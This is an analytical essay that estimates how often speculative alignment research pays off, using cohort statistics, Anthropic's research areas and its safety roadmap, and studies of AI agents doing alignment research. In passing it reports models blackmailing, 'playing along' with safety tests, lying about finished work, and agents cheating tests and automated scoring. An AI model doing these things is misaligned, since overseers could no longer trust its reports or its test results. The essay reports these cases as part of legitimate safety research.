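The corporate papers match alignment teams most closely in their distance from the product. Their authors worked for companies that could use the results, and those companies' competitors could read them. Many alignment researchers are even closer to the product, since they work on the models their employer sells. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found an advantage for papers with industry authors, which suggests that this closeness should help, although patent citations are a poor measure of success for companies that rarely rely on patents.

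The 101 medical discoveries are probably the best guide for speculative alignment research, because the researchers stated a practical hope in advance, as alignment researchers do, and the payoff measured was actual use. The corporate papers are a useful second comparison. Drug trials are a better guide for a method that already works and a company is preparing to use.

These comparisons suggest that a speculative project about the size of one research paper has a 1% to 10% chance of leading to a shipped product. A multi-year programme that tries several approaches should have a better chance, perhaps as high as 30%, but that figure comes from the arithmetic about combining papers, not from a count of programmes.

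The analogy is weak enough that a 20% success rate for a small project would not be very surprising. Models change every few months, trying a new training method is much cheaper than testing a drug on patients, and the researchers often know the people who build the product. But much alignment research concerns problems that current products don't have, so there may be nothing for it to improve yet.

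Data from even a small number of real alignment projects should therefore outweigh these figures. Suppose someone gives the evidence from other fields the same weight as ten alignment projects with a 5% payoff rate, then learns that 4 of 20 actual alignment projects paid off. The combined estimate is (0.5 + 4) / 30, or 15%, which is closer to the 20% rate in the alignment data than to the 5% from other fields.

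## What payoff rate would a fair count of alignment research give?

The best evidence would be a cohort of real alignment projects, including failures, but nobody has published one for the AI companies. Compiling one would require several decisions that seem clerical but can change the payoff rate several-fold. It is safest to make them before looking at any outcomes, because it is easy to drift towards choices that give a pleasing number.

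### Choices to settle first

Anyone counting has to choose a unit: a paper, a team or an agenda (a line of research with a shared aim). The choice affects how OpenAI's Superalignment project is counted. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), part of a series of annual lists of current research, lists only the *name* of the Superalignment team in its "graveyard" of inactive work. A reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the team itself. One of the reviewers replied that the agenda was still alive elsewhere, and the reader accepted this. The project would therefore count as ended if the unit were a team, but as ongoing if it were an agenda. The reviewers call an agenda "an odd unit" because it can be larger than one team and a researcher can work on several agendas.

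A project should enter the count when someone gives it staff or computing power, not when a paper appears, because researchers rarely write papers about ideas that failed in the first month. It is safest to judge whether a project is alignment research by the aim its researchers stated at the time.

A higher level of payoff needs a longer time limit, because a method usually works in an experiment before a company ships it. Seven years passed between Christiano's first writing on the RLHF approach and ChatGPT's release. With a three-year limit, RLHF would count as a failure at level 2 (use in a shipped system) and constitutional training as a success.

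A fair count also needs a rule for partial successes. CriticGPT, OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, is one example, since OpenAI never reported how much it helped ChatGPT. Two totals, a strict one that leaves out doubtful cases and a generous one that includes them, are more informative than a single total that counts each doubtful case as half a point. With half points, a total of three could mean three clear successes or six doubtful ones.

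### Projects too young to judge

Some projects will still be running on the day of the count. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, which means we know that something had not happened by a certain date but not whether it will happen later. Medical researchers face it whenever a trial ends with some patients still alive.

Counting unfinished projects as failures makes the payoff rate too low. Suppose a company starts ten projects every January from 2019 to 2026, and one in five pays off exactly four years after it starts. By January 2027 the company has started 80 projects. The 50 that began by 2023 have produced ten successes, and the other 30 are too recent to have produced any. Dividing 10 by 80 gives 12.5%, although the true rate is 20%. The bias is worse in a growing field, where more of the projects are recent.

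One solution is to count only projects that have had the full time to succeed. This is fair if it excludes all younger projects, including any that have already succeeded. Keeping a quick success such as constitutional training while dropping unfinished projects of the same age would raise the rate.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, makes use of the young projects as well. It works out the chance of a payoff in each year among the projects that someone could observe in that year:

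1. Twenty projects begin, and 2 pay off in their first year. That leaves 90% without a payoff.
2. Of the other 18, 6 are only a year old, so nobody knows how their second year will go.
3. Of the 12 older ones, 3 pay off in their second year. That leaves 75% of this group without a payoff.
4. The estimated share with no payoff after two years is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%, so the estimated payoff rate is 32.5%.

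Counting the six young projects as failures would give 5 out of 20, or 25%. Leaving them out would give 5 out of 14, or 36%, which is too high because all six had already gone a year without succeeding.

Abandoned projects, unlike unfinished ones, should stay in the calculation as projects that haven't paid off, unless someone revives them, as happened with debate. Removing them as "unfinished" would bring back the survivorship bias that the count was meant to avoid.

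The method also assumes that today's young projects will do about as well at each age as the older ones did. That is doubtful in AI. A project that began in 2026 has far better models to work with than one from 2018, and AI agents can now run many of its experiments. But researchers may have tried the easiest ideas first.

### Which lists could serve as a cohort?

The six programmes discussed earlier can't be used to estimate a payoff rate, because they were chosen for having been stopped, redirected or left unused. A fair estimate needs a list of programmes made before their outcomes were known.

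The oldest candidate comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described five research problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects;
- avoiding reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted;
- supervising a system when checking its work is expensive;
- exploring safely while learning;
- coping with situations unlike those in training.

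Olah (2016) announced the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and explained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical, so the team wanted to ground the discussion in real machine-learning research.

Research on the list's problems has had ten years to mature, and the list came out a year before the first major RLHF paper, which Christiano and Amodei also worked on. But because the list consists of problems rather than projects, research on an item can pay off while the problem persists. RLHF arguably helped with expensive supervision by training a model to stand in for human judges, but models trained that way still learned to please their judges in unintended ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems to real cases and examines aspects of them that existing frameworks neglect. Using the list to categorize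 accidents is sensible, but it doesn't show which research projects succeeded or failed.

The annual shallow reviews are closer to what someone counting payoffs needs, since they name dozens of agendas and the people behind them. For the 2023 edition, a researcher writing as Gavin included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. He left out secret work and most academics who don't describe their research as alignment, and warned that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

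A list of active agendas over-represents those that last. Suppose that each year researchers start five agendas that last one year and five that last ten. At any time, 5 of the short ones and 50 of the long ones are active, so the long ones make up 91% of the list but only half of everything started. Gavin remarked that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years before his review, which suggests that many had already disappeared. Following the 2023 list forward would show only what becomes of agendas that were active that year, not of agendas in general.

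The entries also differ in size. Gavin estimated that about 1,000 people worked on RLHF and similar methods, about 30 on Superalignment, and one on each of several theoretical agendas. Counting each entry as one item would give one researcher's agenda the same weight as the work of about 1,000 people.

Research agendas are also hard to track by name. The 2023 review lists an Anthropic agenda called "externalised reasoning oversight", which meant training models to write out their actual reasoning so that people could check it for deception. The 2024 review moved it to a list of agendas with no public results that year. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) has no entry by that name among its active agendas, but it lists 17 results for "chain of thought monitoring", which also supervises models through their written reasoning. Whether the agenda appears to have died or flourished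 therefore depends on whether one tracks its name or its idea.

The 2025 reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. A commenter who appears to work at AE Studio wrote that the three results listed under the company's agenda had invented titles and that one listed critique did not exist. The reviews are a good index, but anyone doing the count would have to check each outcome separately.

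Delaney and colleagues provide a larger sample, the 80 safety papers they found from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Following those papers for ten years would give a decent estimate of the payoff rate for published work, but it would leave out projects that never led to a paper.

The remaining candidate is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, which set out six areas of research in March 2023 and explained the purpose of each. The list is short and comes from one company, but its advantages over the others are that the aims are in writing and that Anthropic has since published a fair amount about the results.

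### A worked count of Anthropic's six areas

The following count is this reference's own illustration, not a published finding. It covers research areas, uses Anthropic's own label, and includes only results after 8 March 2023. "Yes" means public evidence clearly supports a payoff, "arguably" means a reasonable person could disagree, and "open" means there is too little evidence either way. Even a "no" could change later, because the follow-up lasts less than four years.

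Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability "a big, risky bet". It hoped to reverse-engineer networks well enough to audit them as a programmer reviews code. That hasn't happened, but Anthropic reports that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, include interpretability evidence. Its newer Constitutional Classifiers also check Claude's internal activity while customers use it. Such checks don't require reverse-engineering the model, so interpretability only arguably reaches level 2.

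**Scalable oversight** aimed to turn a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of AI supervision. Constitutional AI had already done some of this by March 2023, so the 2022 paper doesn't count here, but a later result does. Kutasov and colleagues had a model revise its answers using the constitution, and Anthropic has used their techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. This is the clearest case of use in a product.

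**Process-oriented learning** rewards a model for following steps that people understand and approve of, instead of for reaching the right result. In 2023 Anthropic thought it might be the most promising way to train safe systems somewhat beyond human ability. There is little public sign of it in Claude. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which rewards results, and newer models solve more problems without writing down their steps. It looks unsuccessful so far, but Anthropic hasn't announced that it failed, so it still counts as open.

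In its work on generalisation, Anthropic wanted to trace models' behaviour to their training data and learn whether a worrying behaviour only superficially echoed the training text or was part of the model's conception of itself. Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude 4's blackmail mainly to a gap in its safety training, and their findings changed how Anthropic trains later models. But they found the gap by comparing training sets, not by tracing particular outputs to particular documents. The same paper is also the main evidence for scalable oversight, so counting it again here is generous.

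**Testing for dangerous failure modes.** The plan was to deliberately train harmful tendencies into small models and study them. Anthropic has used such models to test its arguments that Claude is safe, though Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, says it did so less extensively than intended. The models are useful for testing but aren't part of a shipped system.

**Societal impacts and evaluations.** This area studies AI's effects on society and informs policy. The four levels suit methods for training or testing a model much better than they suit this research, so its level remains undecided.

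Level 4, reducing risk from later and stronger models, is slightly easier to judge in an old cohort than in a new one because some of the later models now exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is later and stronger than the models of March 2023. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that interpretability would be especially valuable if it could reveal a model "playing along" with safety tests, and its researchers later found Sonnet 4.5 doing something close to that. This was a real success for an aim stated in advance, but it is only "arguably" level 4, because finding a problem doesn't by itself reduce the risk and nobody knows whether the technique will work on systems far beyond today's.

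| Area | 1. Works as published | 2. In a shipped system | 3. Measured commercial value | 4. Less risk from later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Yes | Arguably | None shown | Arguably |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | Yes | None shown | Arguably |
| Process-oriented learning | Open | Open | None shown | Open |
| Understanding generalisation | Yes | Arguably | None shown | Arguably |
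| Testing for dangerous failure modes | Yes | No | None shown | Open |
| Societal impacts and evaluations | Open | Open | None shown | Open |
| **Strict rate** | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| **Generous rate** | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 (50%) |

Someone could truthfully report a payoff rate of 67%, 50%, 17% or zero from this one table. If the two areas marked "open" turned out to be successes at level 2, the generous rate for that level would rise to 83%.

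The rate also depends on what counts as one item. Anthropic listed five lines of work within scalable oversight: extensions of Constitutional AI, human-assisted supervision, debate, red-teaming by several models and evaluations written by models. Counting these separately would turn six items into ten. The extension of Constitutional AI would be the only clear success, so the strict rate at level 2 would fall from 17% to 10%.

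These rates also can't be compared directly with the 1% to 10% suggested earlier for a project the size of a single paper, because an area contains many projects. If each area held ten independent projects, an area rate of 17% would imply about 2% per project, and 50% would imply about 7%.

One weakness of the coding is that its rules were set after the outcomes were known. A better study would publish the rules first and have two people code the cases separately.

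### How little a small sample shows

Even perfect coding would leave a great deal of uncertainty. Suppose a cohort contains 12 projects and 2 pay off, a rate of 17%. The Wilson interval is a standard way of finding which true rates are reasonably compatible with such a result. If *q* is the observed rate and *n* the number of projects, its limits are

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

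where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Statisticians choose that value so that, over many samples, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true rate.

For 2 successes in 12, the interval runs from about 5% to 45%, so a company planning 20 projects might expect as few as one success or as many as nine. With 20 successes in 120, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would shrink to between 11% and 24%.

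Most of the intervals for the six Anthropic areas are even wider:

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% to 39% |
| 1 of 6 | 17% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 4 of 6 | 67% | 30% to 90% |

The intervals around the strict and generous rates at level 2 together span 3% to 81%. They account only for chance, and they treat the six areas as independent draws from a larger group. But all six belong to one company that has plenty of computing power and trains its own models. A university group or a poorer company might do worse with the same ideas.

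The count makes it hard to maintain that Anthropic's alignment research never reaches its products, or that every area of it does so within a few years. Between those extremes, the estimated payoff rate depends about as much on the coding rules as on the evidence.

### A record made before the results

Anthropic has also begun to publish safety goals with target dates, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, before it knows whether it will reach them. The archive of finished goals keeps the original wording, later changes and, for some goals, how confident the company was. This is rare, and it makes it harder for the company to quietly drop a goal it missed.

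By 19 October 2026 Anthropic had published results for seven goals, if its two security projects count separately:

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Result, as judged by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Done by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Done on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None given | Done by 8 July |
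| Plan and cost a workplace under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | None given | Main parts "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | "Broadly achieved" |
| Automate the search for weaknesses in safety filters | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Done on 6 October |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired on 19 October |

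The automated search has the clearest result, because Anthropic fixed the test in advance. The company pays outsiders who find ways around its filters, and the new system had to do at least as well as all of them together. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the human competitions ran for weeks or months. The comparison covered only filters for biological weapons, though the original goal also included chemical weapons.

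The two moonshots are harder to score. Anthropic postponed the extreme-security project by four and a half months to free people for more urgent security work, and it built test environments but set aside the physical security controls. The verification project met its target date. Anthropic used to call the technique "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because it thinks the old name suggests too narrow an approach. These changes may well be good engineering judgement, but changing a project's name and scope makes the result harder to compare with the original goal.

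Anthropic completed some parts of its constitution goal. It kept the public constitution up to date and used interpretability in its assessments. It also had a process for checking a sample of training data against the constitution, but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later re-run found nothing either. The training data may already have been consistent with the constitution, or the process may have missed some problems, since it looked only for serious inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect. Planting deliberate errors in the data would help to distinguish these explanations.

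Anthropic then retired the whole goal while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment. A company that published only its successes probably wouldn't have mentioned the checking process, so this entry is a good example of what a fair record should contain.

Anthropic judged that it achieved six of the seven goals, or 86%. A strict count that required the original date and full original scope might include only two (the retention report and the verification prototype), or 29%. It would be harsh to exclude the automated search, which passed its test early but left out chemical weapons, and the moonshot launch, which Anthropic logged one day after its target.

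Neither figure is a payoff rate for speculative alignment research. Anthropic chose goals that it expected to reach, and writing a report is much easier than solving a research problem. Anthropic also judges its own success, and the public version of the Roadmap omits sensitive details. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the goals are "public goals" but not "commitments", so the company can drop them.

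The confidence ratings can't be tested properly yet. Anthropic met both goals in which it had high confidence throughout, but two cases are too few to show much, and "moderate" could mean anything from 40% to 80%. With numerical forecasts, outsiders could measure accuracy using the Brier score described earlier. If Anthropic had given the automated search a 70% chance of success, that forecast would have scored (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, when the search succeeded.

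Most of the goals concern security, misuse or policy. Anthropic listed only the constitution goal under alignment, and since retiring that goal, it has had no alignment goal with a target date on the Roadmap.

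## Would a low payoff rate defeat the business case?

A low payoff rate would not by itself make speculative alignment research a bad investment. The rate doesn't measure the size of the successes, and some are worth far more than others. If only one project in 30 pays off, it can still earn enough to cover the cost of all 30 and leave a profit.

### How uneven the returns are

Economists have good evidence that a few innovations earn most of the money. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight sets of data on inventions and new companies, and found that the top 10% of cases earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, give the details, including these:

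| Sample | Cases | Share of value earned by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| German patents from 1977, renewed for the full term | 772 | 88% |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% |
| Start-ups backed by venture capital (two samples) | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% |
| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% |

Most of these samples leave out early failures. The German sample, for example, includes only patents that their owners thought worth renewing for 18 years. Adding worthless patents would make the returns look even more uneven.

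Scherer and Harhoff concluded that nobody should condemn a technology programme just because many of its projects fail. Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument about charity in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving" for the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. He would consider a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as promising as one that was certain to prevent 500, because their expected values are the same.

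Karnofsky supported this with successes such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. He conceded in a footnote that survivorship bias might affect these examples, but replied that they came from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. This defence is reasonable, because several huge successes among a few dozen large donors would be impressive, but supporting it requires the full list of donors, including those whose money achieved little. Later that year, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to anyone willing to carry it out.

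RLHF might be a success large enough to make up for a low payoff rate. Even $1 billion, the lower of the two illustrative figures for its counterfactual credit, would pay for 500 failed projects at $2 million each.

### A portfolio of 30 projects

Suppose a company funds 30 projects that cost 1 unit each. One returns 100 units and the rest return nothing. The payoff rate is only 3.3%, but the company gets back 3.3 times what it spent.

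Now suppose the company would have gotten three quarters of the successful project's value anyway, because another team was about to invent the same method. The research then added only 25 units. The company spent 30, so it lost money, even though it can truthfully point to a product feature worth 100. It breaks even only if the research caused at least 30% of that value.

Delay raises that threshold. If the company pays all the costs at the start, waits seven years for the result and wants a 15% annual return, 100 units received at the end are worth about 38 at the start. About 80% of the success would then have to be counterfactual.

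A company that funds 30 projects, each with an independent 1 in 30 chance of success, also has a 36% chance of getting nothing, or (29/30)³⁰. With 100 projects, that drops to about 3%. A rich company might accept this risk, but a small one could run out of money before its first success. Scherer and Harhoff warn that returns are so uneven that even a large portfolio remains risky.

Ordinary corporate research is much safer. Scherer and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Edwin Mansfield, which followed research and development projects at 16 companies. On average, 57% of projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return, so about 27% succeeded. At that rate, a company breaks even if each success returns 3.7 times the cost of a project, compared with 30 times in the example. A manager who turns down speculative research may have a better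 use for the money.

### The average depends on a few cases

The portfolio argument depends on the average return, which is even harder to estimate from success stories than the payoff rate. In the example, the average depends almost entirely on one project. If that project returned 20 units instead of 100, the portfolio would lose a third of its cost, and if it returned 300, the portfolio would return ten times its cost.

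Scherer and colleagues found this problem in their own data. They imagined setting aside $1,000 in 1983 for each of 110 high-technology companies that were about to sell shares to the public. By the end of 1995 the $110,000 would have grown to $534,580, slightly more than the $501,908 from investing in the NASDAQ share index. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, supplied 39% of the total, and the other 107 as a group did much worse than the index.

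The researchers then realised that their search had missed Microsoft. A $1,000 investment in Microsoft would have grown to $129,958, so including this one company raises the average by 23%.

More data may not solve the problem. Scherer and colleagues described the most valuable innovations with the formula

*N* = *kV*^−*a*

where *N* is the number of innovations worth at least *V*, and *k* and *a* are constants. For the German patents *a* was 0.87, which means that patents worth at least ten times as much were only about 7.4 times rarer. The rarer patents are therefore worth more in total than the common ones, and the average tends to keep rising as a larger sample catches bigger successes. This happens whenever *a* is below 1, as it was in every sample except the two of new drugs. A different curve, under which the average does eventually settle, fitted most of the full samples better, but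 settling can take a very large number of cases. Alignment research has two famous ones.

Selection makes this worse, because the successes that determine the average are also the ones people hear about. *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (Cochrane, 2004) measured this effect for start-ups. Outsiders learn what a start-up is worth only when it raises more money, goes public or is acquired, and all three are more likely if it is doing well. Correcting for this reduced the estimated average return from 698% to 59%.

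The corrected return is still very high, which supports the portfolio argument. Cochrane attributes it to extreme variation in the returns, not to good results from the typical start-up. For example, an investment that is equally likely to triple or to fall to a third of its value gains 67% on average. Speculative alignment research could have the same pattern, but anyone who judged it by its visible successes could overestimate the return by at least as much as the uncorrected venture figures did.

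### Who keeps the value

So far the example has assumed that the company keeps the full value of its research, but innovators usually keep very little. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the American economics research organisation NBER, gives William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in the postwar economy captured about 2.2% of the total benefit. Their share started at about 7% and then shrank. If the 100 units in the example were the benefit to society and the company kept 2.2% of it, it would have earned 2.2 units for the 30 it spent. The 2.2% is an average for the whole economy, and a company selling AI models might do much better, but it would need to keep 30% to break even.

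Competitors can easily copy alignment methods once a company publishes them, and the developers of RLHF published theirs in detail. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat on over 1.4 million human comparisons, and Anthropic notes that the openly published training recipe for another model, Tülu 3, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. AE Studio claims that competition makes the major laboratories use RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as in constitutional training. But AE Studio offers no evidence for individual laboratories, and a company can use AI feedback without writing a constitution.

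If AE Studio is right, wide adoption weakens the private business case, because a method that every competitor must use gives none of them an advantage for long. Suppose the successful project is worth 10 units a year for ten years, but competitors copy it after two years and end the advantage. The company keeps 20 of the 100 units and loses money on the portfolio, while its customers and competitors get most of the benefit.

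Companies seem to respond to this incentive. Arora and colleagues found that American companies did more research when they used the results in their own inventions and less when competitors used them.

A company that publishes a method still keeps some advantages. It can use the method while the paper is in draft, and in a market growing as fast as AI, a few months' lead can win customers who stay. Its researchers also know which shortcuts failed, which papers rarely explain. Indirect evidence suggests that this expertise is valuable. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues) found that university science affected research at established companies only when it came as inventions or scientists with PhDs, not as published knowledge alone.

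But researchers can resign and take their expertise with them. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, for example, left OpenAI after the 2017 RLHF paper and helped found Anthropic, now OpenAI's main competitor.

The company could keep its methods secret, but that would undermine the safety reason for doing the research. A method that makes powerful AI safer does the most good if every developer uses it. Companies do benefit when their competitors are safer, because one developer's accident could lead to stricter laws or lost customers for all of them. But each company would still prefer someone else to pay for the research that prevents such accidents.

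This also limits how far Karnofsky's argument applies to companies. One of his main reasons for hits-based giving was that philanthropists, unlike companies, don't need to make a profit and can wait decades for results. Skewed returns may therefore be a better argument for charities and governments to fund speculative alignment research than for companies to.

### Problems that users can't see

The argument from past success also assumes that today's speculative research resembles the research that succeeded, but the two often differ in one commercially important way. RLHF and constitutional training improved behaviour that people could judge immediately. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can tell whether it answered the question, rambled or refused for no reason. Developers could measure progress by asking people which answer they preferred, and customers could notice the improvement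 and pay for it.

Much speculative research concerns systems whose work people can't evaluate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why progress in this research is harder. Researchers improving a model's capabilities can train it, test it, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely release a powerful model to find out whether it will do something terrible. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real danger.

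Combining the substitutes is difficult too. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues worry that researchers could misjudge how independent the errors are and declare a dangerous model safe, even if every individual study were correct.

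Customers also find it hard to tell a safe model from one that only looks safe, so they have little reason to pay extra for the safe one. Research on such problems may have no buyer until a visible failure creates demand, and by then the company may have funded the research for years.

The growing use of AI agents is a good reason to think the business case would survive a low payoff rate. An agent may write thousands of lines of code overnight, and the person who assigned the work may not have time to read it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished 29% of the time. Real customers rarely assign impossible tasks, so these rates exaggerate the everyday problem, but a business that relies on agents still has a reason to want honest reports from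 them.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) makes the related prediction that scalable oversight, which people have mostly discussed as theory, may soon become a practical need if models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to check. AI developers would be among the first to have that need, since they use agents heavily. A company could then justify oversight research by the work it saves its own engineers, without waiting for customers to ask for it.

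This is evidence that people need better oversight, but not of how much they would pay for it. Customers will also probably want protection mainly from failures that somebody eventually discovers. A business that finds out months later that an agent faked its test results will want a more honest agent, but it won't demand protection from a model that behaves perfectly until it has enough power to do serious harm. Agents probably create a buyer for part of the speculative agenda, but perhaps not for research on deliberate, well-hidden deception.

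### Can AI make the attempts cheaper?

If AI agents can do the research, each attempt may cost much less, and a portfolio could still be profitable at a lower payoff rate. Anthropic tested this in April 2026 on weak-to-strong training, the problem from OpenAI's Superalignment team in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four existing methods. The best of these recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong one. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, shared their findings and recovered 97%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

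The best method also did well on new types of task, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But when the team tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was only half a point, which could have been chance. The team tried only one idea and a simple way of scoring it, so this isn't strong evidence that such methods can't transfer. So far, the project has reached level 1 (the method works as published) but not level 2 (use in a shipped system).

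#### The August study

A second Anthropic project, by Chen and colleagues, covered the ten kinds of alignment failure described earlier. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to close the gap between a small model's score and a perfect score on three to five tests at once. The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't score well by improving one test alone.

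An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. On the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from every result, while the people had to submit an idea without testing and revising it. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was probably partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical error of 2 points, the top one would appear about 5 points better than it was. To guard against this, the researchers used tests that the agents had never seen, and the leading method beat the untrained model on these tests for all ten failures.

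The methods may also have made the models less useful. According to Anthropic's online account, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These cases still passed the study's check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Customers care a lot about whether a model follows instructions, so a company would want a much stricter check before shipping any of these methods.

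A further experiment came closer to a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is an impressive result for a dataset of only about 2,400 examples, but the experiment covered only ten failures and didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training.

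#### What cheap attempts change

If agents cut the cost of each project by 90%, the 30 projects would cost 3 units. The company would then profit even if only a quarter of the success were counterfactual, because that quarter would return 25 units. But competitors can run similar agents. If they could find the same method a few weeks later, the counterfactual share might fall to a tiny fraction, and the company could lose money again.

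People also have to recognise the good results. AE Studio argues that AI-run alignment research would clearly be worthwhile even if only about 1% of its output were useful. That is plausible when checking is cheap and accurate. If an expert spends an hour on each of 100 results at $150 an hour, finding the useful one costs $15,000. But if the expert wrongly approves 5% of the other 99, the company will end up with about five bad results for every good one and won't know which is which.

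Such mistakes are a bigger danger on problems without a reliable test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training an AI to win human approval removes only the errors people notice. Even with automatic scoring, some of Anthropic's agents cheated. In the April study, they worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In August, the researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

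Both studies also used problems that a computer could score quickly. Some serious failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment on them would be slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues suggest that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

Cheap experiments could even draw money away from the hardest problems. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that when starting a business became cheaper, investors put small sums into more start-ups and abandoned them more readily. Ideas that could be tested quickly and cheaply gained the most, while complex technologies received a smaller share. AI companies might likewise fund hundreds of quick attempts to reduce sycophancy and neglect research on supervising superhuman systems.

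Wen and colleagues hope for the opposite. They argue that giving agents well-defined problems would free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones, and that a general solution to weak-to-strong training could help agents learn to do research that nobody can score automatically. Their method did not measurably improve Sonnet 4, which suggests that such a solution is still some way off.
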